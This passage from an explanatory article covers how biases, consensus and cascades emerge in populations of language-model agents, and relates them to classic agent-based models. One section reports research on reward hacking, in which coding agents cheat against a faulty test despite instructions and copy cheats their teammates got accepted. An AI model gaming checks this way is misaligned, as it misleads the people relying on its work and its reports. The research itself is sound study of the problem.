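Testing an agent with an empty memory would not reveal this, because the answer would be 50% however often someone repeated the test. Testing the agent with each possible memory and averaging the results would give 52.5%, which is still far too low, because twice as many agents in the settled population last heard A as last heard B. The result is also sensitive to small probabilities. If an agent that last heard A said B with probability 0.20 instead of 0.05, the share of A would fall to one third, even though every agent would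 still repeat what it last heard at least 80% of the time.

### The mean-field equation

The same bookkeeping works for the real table, with 1,365 memory states instead of the toy's three (empty, heard A and heard B). Flint and colleagues use mean-field theory, which describes a large population by the fraction of agents in each state and ignores chance fluctuations and local detail. If x_k is the fraction of agents in memory state k, then

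dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)

The left side is the rate at which that fraction changes. In one unit of time, each agent has one encounter on average.

The term −x_k accounts for agents leaving state k. Every encounter rewrites an agent's memory, so the rate of leaving equals the fraction of agents currently in that state.

The double sum adds agents to state k. In a well-mixed population, the chance that an encounter pairs an agent in state i with one in state j is x_i times x_j. The factor P_k(i,j) is the probability that the agent in state i ends that encounter in state k. The sum over every i and j covers all the ways an agent can end up in state k, including starting there and staying. For example, an agent that remembers five encounters in which both sides played A stays in the same state if both sides play A again.

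P_k(i,j) comes straight from the response table. Let q(i) be the probability that an agent in state i plays the first word. The encounter can then change that agent's memory in four ways:

- Both agents play the first word, with probability q(i)q(j).
- The agent plays the first word and its partner the second, with probability q(i)(1 − q(j)).
- The agent plays the second word and its partner the first, with probability (1 − q(i))q(j).
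- Both play the second word, with probability (1 − q(i))(1 − q(j)).

Each outcome leads to one particular new memory, and P_k(i,j) is zero for every other state k.

In the toy population, an agent's next memory depends only on what its partner says. Once every agent has met someone, the equation for the fraction that last heard A reduces to

dx_A/dt = −x_A + 0.95x_A + 0.10(1 − x_A) = 0.10 − 0.15x_A

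This is zero when x_A is two thirds. Below that value the fraction grows, and above it the fraction shrinks.

A fixed point is a state of the population that no longer changes. In the real game, the main candidates are full agreement on one word or the other. Full agreement is a fixed point only if an agent whose memory contains only one word is certain to play that word again. The toy agents sometimes say B after hearing A, so their population stays mixed.

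A fixed point may still be unstable. Flint and colleagues tested this by calculating whether a tiny fraction of agents with a different memory would grow or shrink. The agreement is stable if the fraction shrinks. Its growth rate is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix derived from the equation. For Llama 3.1 choosing between "straight" and "gay", the rate is 0.255 when everyone agrees on "straight", so a few deviations would spread, and −0.060 when everyone agrees on "gay", so they would die out.

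An agent that says "gay" to a partner leaves the word in the partner's memory, where it can affect what the partner says to others. Like an infection, the deviation spreads if each remembered copy of the word leads, on average, to more than one new copy before it drops out of memory.

### Amplified, induced and reversed preferences

Flint and colleagues simulated groups of 24 agents based on GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. They used eleven pairs of words, most of them with social meaning, and ran each combination 1,000 times. They found three ways in which a group's preference can differ from that of an agent with an empty memory:

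- **Amplified:** Agents start with a preference for "Mexican" over "American", and the group chooses "Mexican" more often than a single agent does.
- **Induced:** Agents start with no preference between "White" and "African", but the group tends to settle on "African".
- **Reversed:** Agents start with a preference for "straight" over "gay", but the group tends to settle on "gay".

These examples hold for both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The minimal naming game can produce only amplification, because its agents have a fixed preference. Induction and reversal require agents whose preference changes with their history.

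Groups whose agents start with nearly the same preference can also settle on different words. Given a choice between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his".

As groups grow, the favoured word wins more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of the runs that reached agreement in groups of 3, 72.0% in groups of 10, 98.1% in groups of 100 and practically all in groups of 1,000. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Pairs of Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "short" and "tall" settled on the same word in every run, while Qwen's choice between "Black" and "White" remained partly random up to about 10,000 agents.

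The mean-field equation explains why population size matters. For some combinations only one agreement is stable, while for others both are, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. All memories start empty, so a very large population always starts from the same point and follows the same path. In a small group, a few early draws can put one word well ahead, and the agents' memories then fill up with it before the overall tendency takes effect. This is why small groups often agree within a few rounds, sometimes on the word that a large group would never choose.

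A few combinations did not reliably reach agreement. Large Llama 3.1 groups could fail to settle on "less" or "more", and the equation shows that both agreements are unstable, so the population moves away from either one. These groups also had trouble with "old" and "young", where one agreement is unstable and the other is on the border between stable and unstable. For Qwen's choice between "husband" and "wife", agreement on the favoured word is stable and agreement on the other is borderline. Large groups therefore settled reliably, while a few runs with small groups did not. These failures are good evidence for the approach because the same table accounts for both them and the successful agreements.

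### What counts as studying an agent alone

Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". This is true if "analyzing" means asking an agent with an empty memory which word it prefers.

However, Flint and colleagues also studied an isolated agent. Every entry in their table comes from one model responding to one prompt, so measuring it doesn't require a group. From the full table and the rules for how agents interact, they could derive the biases, the effect of group size and even the failures to agree. So a group can contradict what its members prefer in isolation and still behave in a way that follows from their individual responses.

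Testing one agent's preference therefore does not show that a group is safe, even when the group's behaviour follows from the agents' responses. But this explanation reduces the group's behaviour to a table of responses measured from outside the agents. Whether knowing the circuits behind those responses would add anything is a separate question.

### When the table is too large to measure

The method works because the game is small. Each additional encounter in memory multiplies the number of states by about four, so ten remembered encounters would require about 1.4 million entries, and fifteen would require about 1.4 billion. The number of states also grows with the number of words. In the ten-letter game, each encounter has 100 possible outcomes, so a memory of five encounters has about ten billion possible states.

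Most of those states would rarely occur, so a researcher could in principle measure only the common ones. But researchers usually find out which states are common by running the group, which the table was supposed to make unnecessary.

Agents that write freely have no practical table, because there are too many possible messages to list. Flint and colleagues took a small step towards free writing by letting agents add a short justification to each choice. Groups of neutral agents again developed a bias that grew with group size, but the cost of running the models limited how large the groups could be. Whether these groups also reverse their members' preferences needs further testing. The results suggest that the bias is not limited to one-word messages, though nobody has derived it for these groups from a complete set of responses.

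The usual alternative is to fit a simple formula to a sample of responses. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaces each agent with a formula that has two to twelve adjustable numbers, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's decisions. When all agents react to the same group-wide quantity, such as an inflation rate, the error in the predicted average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of agents N grows. Others use small neural networks instead of formulas. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes one such system, Light Society, and its tests include a network of 10,000 agents. Any such shortcut risks removing the small asymmetries that decide the result, as they do in the toy population.

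### Agents that see the whole group

A fitted formula works well in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), a study of majority-following. The agents have no memory and earn no points. They start evenly split between two opinions, which are meaningless labels. The experimenters repeatedly pick one agent, show it a list of all the other agents with their current opinions, and ask which opinion it wants to support.

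In a group of 50, each list has 49 entries, so there are 2⁴⁹ possible lists, or more than 500 trillion. De Marzo and colleagues summarise each list by one number, m, which is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the group is evenly split. For nine of the ten models they tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed the curve

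P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent ignores the list and chooses at random. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and sometimes went against small majorities.

The value β = 1 is a threshold. When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so at β = 1 the probability of choosing an opinion is almost equal to the share of agents that already hold it. A small lead then neither grows nor shrinks on average. When β is above 1, agents exaggerate small leads and the group moves toward one side. The population settles where m = tanh(βm), which has a nonzero solution only if β is greater than 1.

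Unanimity requires a higher β. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents will have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, a group can become unanimous only by a rare coincidence, and the expected time this takes grows exponentially with group size.

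For most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that β drops below the threshold for unanimity at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tested. The limit on group size tended to be higher for models that scored better on a general knowledge test. The researchers compared it to the limit for informal human groups, which they put at about 200.

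Newer results suggest that the limit has more to do with handling long lists than with social ability. Itkin repeated the measurement on six models and found no decline in β for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek. β did decline for GPT-4o, but not when the prompt included the number of agents on each side. Itkin concludes that the models with a limit have trouble reading a slight majority off a long list. But GPT-4o did equally well on short and long lists when asked only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues had found that list length had little effect on simple counting. It seems more likely that GPT-4o can find the majority when asked to, but does so less reliably when asked only for its own opinion.

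Itkin says the models without a decline have no critical size, but this means only that their β stays above 1. DeepSeek's β stays at about 1.9. By the formula above, a large DeepSeek group would settle with about 97% of its agents on one side, and unanimity would become difficult beyond about 45 agents.

Larger groups therefore made the outcome more certain in the naming game but made agreement harder in the majority experiment. The difference lies in what the agents see. In the naming game, an agent sees only its own recent encounters, so its prompt looks the same in a group of ten as in a group of 10,000, and one response table works for every size. In the majority experiment, the prompt gets longer with every agent added, so a curve measured in a group of 50 may be wrong for a group of 500.

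Both experiments also give every agent the same kind of view of the group. Baumann and Starnini note that most predictions of this kind have assumed a well-mixed population, whereas agents on a network may differ in how many others they can see.

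## Networks, local context and unequal agents

When agents interact only with fixed neighbours, the pattern of connections can change the group's outcome even if each agent's response rule stays the same. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the response tables from the two-word naming game to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In the sparsest network, each agent kept the same four randomly chosen partners for the whole run.

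Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When its agents chose between "she" and "he", "she" won every run in well-mixed populations of 10,000, while "he" won 95% of the runs on the four-partner network.

The network can also determine whether a group agrees. Large well-mixed groups of Llama 3.1 agents fail to settle on "old" or "young", but on the four-partner network they settled in every run. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the partners before each encounter, agreement disappeared again. Agreement therefore depends on repeated contact making neighbours' memories more alike. The mean-field equation for a well-mixed population cannot capture this effect because it treats the memories of two partners as independent. A simulation using the same response table can capture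 it if the simulation includes who meets whom.

An agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. On a network with a few highly connected agents, or hubs, Passaro and colleagues added agents that always played the losing word. The median share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest partners.

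In all these cases, the same table works on every network because the prompt does not mention how many partners an agent has. But many agents will see more information about their contacts. For instance, a social media post may show how many of an agent's contacts have shared it.

### Measuring the decision to share

Baumann and Starnini studied this case with networks of 1,000 agents, all running the small open model Mistral 7B. They prompted each agent to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. Each agent saw a post, along with how many of the accounts it followed supported that post, and had to answer yes or no to sharing it. Two of the four posts were about limiting or stopping migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about the right to own a gun.

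A cascade starts when a few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, share the post. Their contacts then decide whether to share it too. An agent that declines gets to decide again whenever more of its contacts share, and an agent that shares cannot undo this. The cascade ends when no new agents share in a round.

The response function for this game is

f(m,k) = the probability of sharing in a single decision when m of the agent's k contacts have shared

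Baumann and Starnini measured it by asking one agent 200 times for each combination of m and k, at 147 different numbers of contacts between 1 and 155. This took about two million queries per post.

Threshold models such as Granovetter's usually assume that people react either to the fraction of their contacts who have acted or to the number. Neither alone determined whether these agents shared a post. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared it, the agent did so at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The number needed for an even chance of sharing also varied, from about 6 for an agent with 20 contacts (30%) to about 15 for one with 152 (10%).

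The content of a post affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent passed on the gun post 82% of the time and each of the other posts at most 23% of the time.

### From one decision to a cascade

Because agents get repeated chances, the probability of sharing by the end is higher than f. Someone who finishes with m sharing contacts has faced the decision once at each count from 1 to m, or until it shared. It has failed to share only if it declined every time, so the probability that it has shared is

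F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)] × [1 − f(2,k)] × … × [1 − f(m,k)]

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of sharing when one of its contacts is sharing, 20% when two are and 30% when three are. It declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, so it shares about half the time even though its chance of sharing at any single decision is at most 30%. Multiplying the probabilities is correct because the agents don't remember declining before.

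There are two ways to get from F to the size of a cascade. One is to simulate the network with random draws in place of the language model. The other is a version of mean-field theory for networks, which solves for q, the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that shares:

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ_k w_k A(k,q)

The agent at the end of the link is a seed with probability ρ₀. If it is not a seed, it has k contacts with probability w_k, which gives extra weight to well-connected agents because more links lead to them. Such an agent ends up sharing with probability A(k,q), which is the average of F over how many of its other k − 1 contacts share, each with probability q. Starting from q = 0 and recalculating q until it stops changing gives its value at the end of the cascade.

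The same theory explains why the gun post behaved differently on a sparse network where agents had two contacts on average. A tiny seed can spread through the whole network if each new sharer alone persuades more than one further agent on average. This number was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the other three. At 0.79 the cascade nearly sustains itself, and a seed of 1.6% spread the post to about 73% of the network. The reach of the other posts increased gradually with the size of the seed.

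Baumann and Starnini then ran the full populations, with a language model making every decision. They tested every post on three kinds of network, with up to 12 seed sizes and 100 cascades for each size. Both predictions came close to the real cascades, including the seed size at which a post suddenly reached most of the agents. The police post, and to a lesser extent the post on limiting migration, spread slightly earlier than predicted.

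Baumann and Starnini point out that the match is less surprising than it looks. The agents have no memory and see only the post, m and k, so f describes them completely. The small departures are therefore a little odd, and the experiment mainly tests what researchers have to measure.

### Why an average response fails

Measuring f at every number of contacts takes a lot of work, so a single curve for all agents would be convenient. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging their measured curves, treating each as a function of the fraction of contacts that had shared. The predictions were worst for the most unequal networks, where most agents had three to five contacts and a few had more than a hundred. In those networks, the predicted final size of the cascade was off by 17 to 38% of all agents on average.

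The reason is that a plain average gives each number of contacts equal weight, however many agents have that number. In these networks, agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the population but 94% of the weight in the average. The averaged agent therefore responded much like a hub, which shares after a smaller fraction of its contacts have shared. Calculations using the averaged agent predicted that a seed of 1% or less would set off a large cascade, but the measured responses showed that the required seed was between 4% and 13%.

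Better averages helped only partly. The mean error over all posts and networks fell from 0.140 to 0.090 when each curve was weighted by the number of agents it applied to, and to 0.076 when it was weighted by how often links lead to those agents. Each change made the prediction worse in three of the twelve cases.

A response curve measured in one large group, as in the majority-following experiments, did even worse. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the curve measured at 155 contacts. Every post took over every network from the smallest seed when they applied the curve to the fraction of contacts who had shared a post, but posts hardly spread when they applied it to the number of those contacts.

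One might hope to keep the average and multiply the result by a correction for how unequal the network is. To see why this fails, consider the approximate formula they derived for the error:

error ≈ Σ W(m,k) × δF(m,k)

Here δF(m,k) is the gap between the true and the averaged response at one combination of m and k, and W(m,k) is the effect of a gap there on the final size. W is large for combinations that agents often encounter during the cascade, and it rises steeply near the tipping point. Two posts with gaps of the same overall size can therefore affect the final size differently if only one has its gaps where W is large. Indeed, the four posts hardly differed in how strongly the response depended on the number of contacts, but on the same network the error relative to that dependence differed by a factor of about two.

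The direction of the error can also vary with the network. On the sparse network, the average gave a 45% chance of sharing the gun post when one contact in three had shared, but the measured chance was 82%. The average therefore underestimated the cascade by as much as half the population. On the other networks, it overestimated the cascade for the same post.

None of this arises when all agents have the same number of contacts, because the averaged curve is then the measured one. The findings come from one model, one prompt and four posts. A different model might well react to fractions alone, but researchers would have to measure it at several numbers of contacts to find out.

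### When the agents are different models

A population that mixes models needs at least one response function for each model. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may need more. In the study, seven open models labelled short texts ten times each, for example as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, one of them, the judge, saw the other's label and explanation and answered again. An influence score measured how far the judge's probabilities moved toward the other model's answer, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (as far as possible).

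Most scores were above 0.5, and neither size nor confidence reliably predicted which models would persuade which others. Google's Gemma 27B had an average score of 0.89 as a judge on the sarcasm task, even though it almost always gave the same label when it judged a text ten times on its own. A test of that consistency would have suggested a low score.

Average scores varied about twice as much between judges (standard deviation 0.19) as between speakers (0.10). The speaker still mattered, in a way that experiments with identical copies would miss. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17 to 79% less susceptible to other models than to a copy of itself, depending on the task, while Llama 70B was 13 to 27% more susceptible to others.

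The judge received the speaker's label and explanation, so one response function per model could cover every pairing if it took the whole text as input. Such a function is far too large to measure. If researchers shorten the input to "one peer disagrees", they lose whatever makes one model's explanations more persuasive than another's and have to measure each pairing separately.

### A law fitted to groups

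Researchers can observe groups and look for a rule that fits their behaviour, instead of measuring agents one at a time. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physics of Agents* with about 10,000 groups, nearly all with 32 agents running one of four small models. Some groups discussed mathematics problems with two possible answers, and others discussed political statements. Each agent had its own persona or, for mathematics, a different solved problem as an example.

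Every link in a network was either friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt grouped incoming messages accordingly, by whether the agent tended to agree or disagree with their sources. In each of eight rounds, the agents read their neighbours' latest messages, chose an answer and wrote two sentences supporting it.

El and colleagues described these groups with a version of the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. In that model each atom has a spin of +1 or −1 and tends to align with its neighbours, while heat causes random flips. Here the spin s_i is agent i's current answer. If A_i is the sum of the current answers of its friendly neighbours and B_i the sum for its unfriendly ones, the rule is

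P(s_i = +1 next round) = σ(β₊A_i − β₋B_i + β₀(A_i + B_i) + g_i)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The term g_i is the agent's own leaning, which El and colleagues estimated from numerical summaries of its persona and the question. The three β values, called couplings, measure the extra pull of a friendly link, the push of an unfriendly one and the effect of having any link.

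A friendly neighbour thus has a total weight of β₊ + β₀, and an unfriendly one β₀ − β₋. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, these weights were 3.00 and −0.47. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, the unfriendly neighbour's weight was positive, so agents moved slightly toward sources that the prompt said they tended to disagree with. On this basis, El and colleagues argue that most groups drifted toward consensus because the push between opposing camps was too weak to keep them apart.

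The rule has 19 adjustable numbers, fitted separately for each model and question type to match how agents in the training groups changed from one round to the next. The test used new questions and a score that gives equal weight to agents that changed their answers and agents that did not, so always predicting "no change" earns 50. The rule scored between 75 and 86 when predicting only the next round. It scored between 61 and 77 when predicting all eight rounds from the opening answers, because errors accumulated.

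The rule also worked on types of network absent from the training data. For GPT-4o-mini on three new types, it scored 85 to 98 for the next round and 60 to 89 over a whole discussion.

For a mixed group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rule's next-round scores were 82 on political statements and 80 on mathematics. This was a weaker test, because El and colleagues refitted the rule to this group's discussions and used the same network for training and testing. Over whole discussions of mathematics, a simpler rule in which every agent follows the group's average opinion scored slightly higher (71 against 67).

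### Identical groups that end differently

El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, network and question. They sorted the results into five types, such as a lasting majority, a reversed majority or a lasting split, and found that repeated runs often fell into different types. The runs differed only in the random sampling of answers and messages. As in the letter game, even a complete explanation of the agents would not have been enough to predict how a particular run would end.

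They therefore also compared how common each type was in real groups and in groups simulated with the fitted rule. The shares differed by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for political statements. The simulated agents switched back and forth too often, but these errors largely cancelled out at the group level.

Runs probably disagreed more here than they would on ordinary questions, because El and colleagues had selected questions on which the agents' own answers varied most. Even so, runs sometimes agreed. On one question, a group kept its initial majority in all four runs on a random network and reversed it in all four runs on a square grid. El and colleagues describe such clear-cut cases as uncommon.

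A fair test of any explanation of group behaviour should therefore require it to predict the probability of each outcome. A single run provides little evidence for or against a forecast.

### Two kinds of law

Baumann and Starnini arrive at a formula for what one agent does next, given its neighbours, and so do El and colleagues. But the numbers in the two formulas come from different sources, which affects what each formula's success is evidence for.

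Baumann and Starnini measured an agent outside any group, then predicted the behaviour of groups without using data from those groups. Their result supports the claim that the parts and their arrangement are enough to predict a group's behaviour, at least for agents this simple. El and colleagues estimated their couplings from changes of opinion inside groups, so their result shows that a short formula can describe these groups, but it is not evidence that knowledge of the parts alone would have been enough.

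The fitted couplings also reflect influences that the formula omits. The formula includes only which answer each neighbour holds, but the real agents read their neighbours' arguments. If one answer usually came with better arguments, the couplings would include some of that effect. They might then fail for agents that wrote longer or weaker messages, and correcting them would require observing new groups.

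Researchers could connect the two approaches by experimenting on a single agent. The agents in these groups read only the latest messages, so researchers could give one agent prepared sets of messages, estimate the couplings from its answers, and compare these estimates with the values fitted to groups. If the estimates matched the fitted values, the group law would follow from measurements of one agent.

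Fitting to groups has a practical advantage because the data come from situations that groups produce, so researchers don't have to guess which ones to test.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest example of how testing the wrong situation can mislead researchers. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, which received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

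Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the programs teammates had submitted and whether each was accepted or rejected. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In these teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone but received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and did not receive the sentence. The first instances of cheating therefore did not require influence from other agents.

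Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid concludes that evaluating agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour. As with the biases in the naming game, this is true only if the agent has no history to respond to. One of the 17 experiments measured individual agents with different numbers of accepted cheats in the record, and it would have revealed the danger:

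| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is part of a response function, much like f(m,k). An evaluator could write the record in advance and obtain this part without running a team. But someone who has only seen the model work alone has little reason to think a record of accepted cheats is worth testing.

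Vaid also used a probe on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale where working alone scored 0 and explicit permission scored 1, seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and seeing the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This fits the idea that the model treats acceptance as permission. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, and the probe does not show that the model acts on this information.

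Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent had six neighbours and saw their latest code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share ended at 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

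The planted cheater cannot account for all of the cheating, because it had only six neighbours and 11% of the unplanted agents in a network is about 21. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, so some agents probably started cheating without an example to copy.

One agent's behaviour may be enough to predict the spread. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions for the growth or decline of cheating from an agent's chance of copying when exactly one of the examples it sees is a cheat. This chance differs widely between models. A rough version of this reasoning works for Vaid's networks. A new cheater has five neighbours besides the one it copied, and about a quarter of those are planted honest agents, which leaves about 3.75 that might copy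 it. Cheating should grow at first if each of them does so with a probability above 1/3.75, or about 27%.

Vaid measured that probability with prepared records of six teammates. With one unlabelled cheat among the six, 61 of 80 agents cheated (76%). With one warning added, 12 of 80 did (15%). The first figure is above the threshold and the second is below it, which is consistent with cheating growing in silent networks and being much lower in networks with warnings.

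The calculation predicts the right direction but would not have given reliable numbers. It ignores that neighbours often share neighbours, and the 76% is well above the 44% that Vaid observed among exposed agents in the networks. The response also depends on the task. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although they ran the same model and a planted agent cheated in every round.

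## What agent-based models show about predicting aggregates

An agent-based model simulates components that each follow a rule and interact to produce an aggregate result. The modeller wrote the rules and so already knows them. If the aggregate is still surprising, the difficulty must lie in working out the aggregate from the rules. Social scientists, mathematicians and physicists have worked on this problem for decades, using models of riots, housing and traffic.

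### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

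If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a single troublemaker among them.

Predicting the outcome does not require a simulation. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

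r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The calculation is trivial, but it needs the whole distribution of thresholds. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final share of rioters climbs slowly to about 6%. Just above 12.2, it jumps to nearly everyone.

How precisely the components must be described therefore depends on the state of the group. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers, the crowd that had produced one rioter still rarely produced more than five to ten, while the crowd that had produced 100 usually produced only one. A forecast that ignored friendships would therefore have been roughly right about the small riot but usually wrong about the large one.

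Small probabilities can matter as much as exact thresholds. If each of the two people with threshold 2 in the second crowd had a 10% chance per round of joining a lone rioter, the chance that neither had joined after 20 rounds would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Once one of them joined, everyone else would follow. A researcher who rounded the 10% down to zero would predict one rioter in a crowd that nearly always produces 100. The letter game posed the same problem, since rare departures from copying decided which letter won.

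### From simulated segregation to proof

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, arranged 35 stars and 35 zeros in a random line to represent two kinds of people. Each person wants at least four of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind, and anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition. At the start, 26 people were dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves, the line consisted of six solid blocks with an average of 12 people, and 81.5% of neighbours were alike. The preferences did not require this much separation, since a line of alternating stars and zeros would have satisfied everyone except perhaps some near the ends.

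In Schelling's model, pieces on a board of 13 by 16 squares moved to vacant squares when they were dissatisfied with their neighbours. Starting the moves from a corner or from the centre gave different final maps, but both were strongly segregated. Someone who knew the rules and had seen a few runs could therefore forecast the amount of segregation, but not where each piece would end up.

A few runs on a small board cannot show what happens in a large city, though. *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* (Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues, 2012) studies two kinds of people living on a ring. Each person looks at w neighbours on either side and is satisfied if at least half of them are of their own kind. At each step, two people chosen at random swap places if they are of opposite kinds and both dissatisfied. The paper proves that the average length of a block of same-kind neighbours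 in the final state is at most of the order of w², however many people live on the ring.

The proof depends on what they call a firewall, a run of w + 1 people of the same kind. Every member has the other w members within sight, which is half of the 2w neighbours, so all of them are satisfied for good and the run can never break up. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A random starting arrangement has stretches where one kind is clearly more common. The chance of finding one within any 6w consecutive places does not shrink as w grows.
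2. People of the rarer kind in such a stretch are dissatisfied and tend to leave. With a probability of at least the order of 1/w, they all leave before outside changes can interfere, and the stretch becomes a firewall.
3. Starting from any person, one therefore passes about w stretches of 6w places before reaching a firewall of a given kind, a distance of the order of w². A block of stars cannot extend past a firewall of zeros, so blocks stay short.

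To justify the second step, Brandt and colleagues had to show that the numbers of dissatisfied people of each kind stay nearly equal. They used differential equations to approximate how common each local pattern is, much like the mean-field equation for the naming game, and proved that the approximation error is negligible on a large ring.

The result implies that on a ring of a million people, the length of blocks would still be set by how far people look, and most people would live fairly close to someone of the other group. Schelling's blocks of 12 look like large-scale segregation because his line had only 70 people. Brandt and colleagues note that results from small simulations may not hold for large populations.

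Earlier mathematical work by the economist Peyton Young had reached the opposite conclusion. He analysed a version of the model in which people very occasionally make a move that leaves them worse off, and found that complete segregation results in the long run. Allowing these rare moves therefore changes the outcome from short blocks to a ring split in two.

The answer also changes when people live on a grid instead of a line. *Unperturbed Schelling segregation in two or three dimensions* (2015) gave the first rigorous analysis of grids where people make no such occasional mistakes, more than forty years after Schelling's board. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2015) proved that when people require slightly less than half of their neighbours to be alike, single-kind regions grow to a size exponential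 in the area of a neighbourhood. Doubling how far people look quadruples that area, which raises the size of the regions to roughly its fourth power, whereas on the ring it multiplies the limit on block length by about four.

These results do not establish why real cities are segregated. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and the notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. Whether a set of rules predicts a pattern is a separate question from whether growing the pattern from those rules explains it.

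### Deriving a traffic jam

Traffic offers a case where a short calculation gives the exact point at which a group changes its behaviour. The physicist Masako Bando and others introduced the optimal-velocity model in 1995. Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, write it as a rule for each car's acceleration:

dv/dt = a[V(h) − v]

Here v is the car's speed, h is the distance to the car ahead, and V(h) is the speed the driver considers best at that distance. The number a measures how quickly the driver adjusts v towards V(h). If every car is the same distance h from the car ahead and travels at V(h), nobody accelerates and traffic flows evenly.

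To find out whether even flow lasts, suppose the car ahead drifts slightly back and forth around its proper position. Call its displacement y and the follower's displacement x. For small displacements, V is nearly a straight line with slope V′, so the follower's rule becomes

d²x/dt² = a[V′(y − x) − dx/dt]

If y oscillates at a rate ω, then so does x, and solving the equation gives the relative size of the two oscillations:

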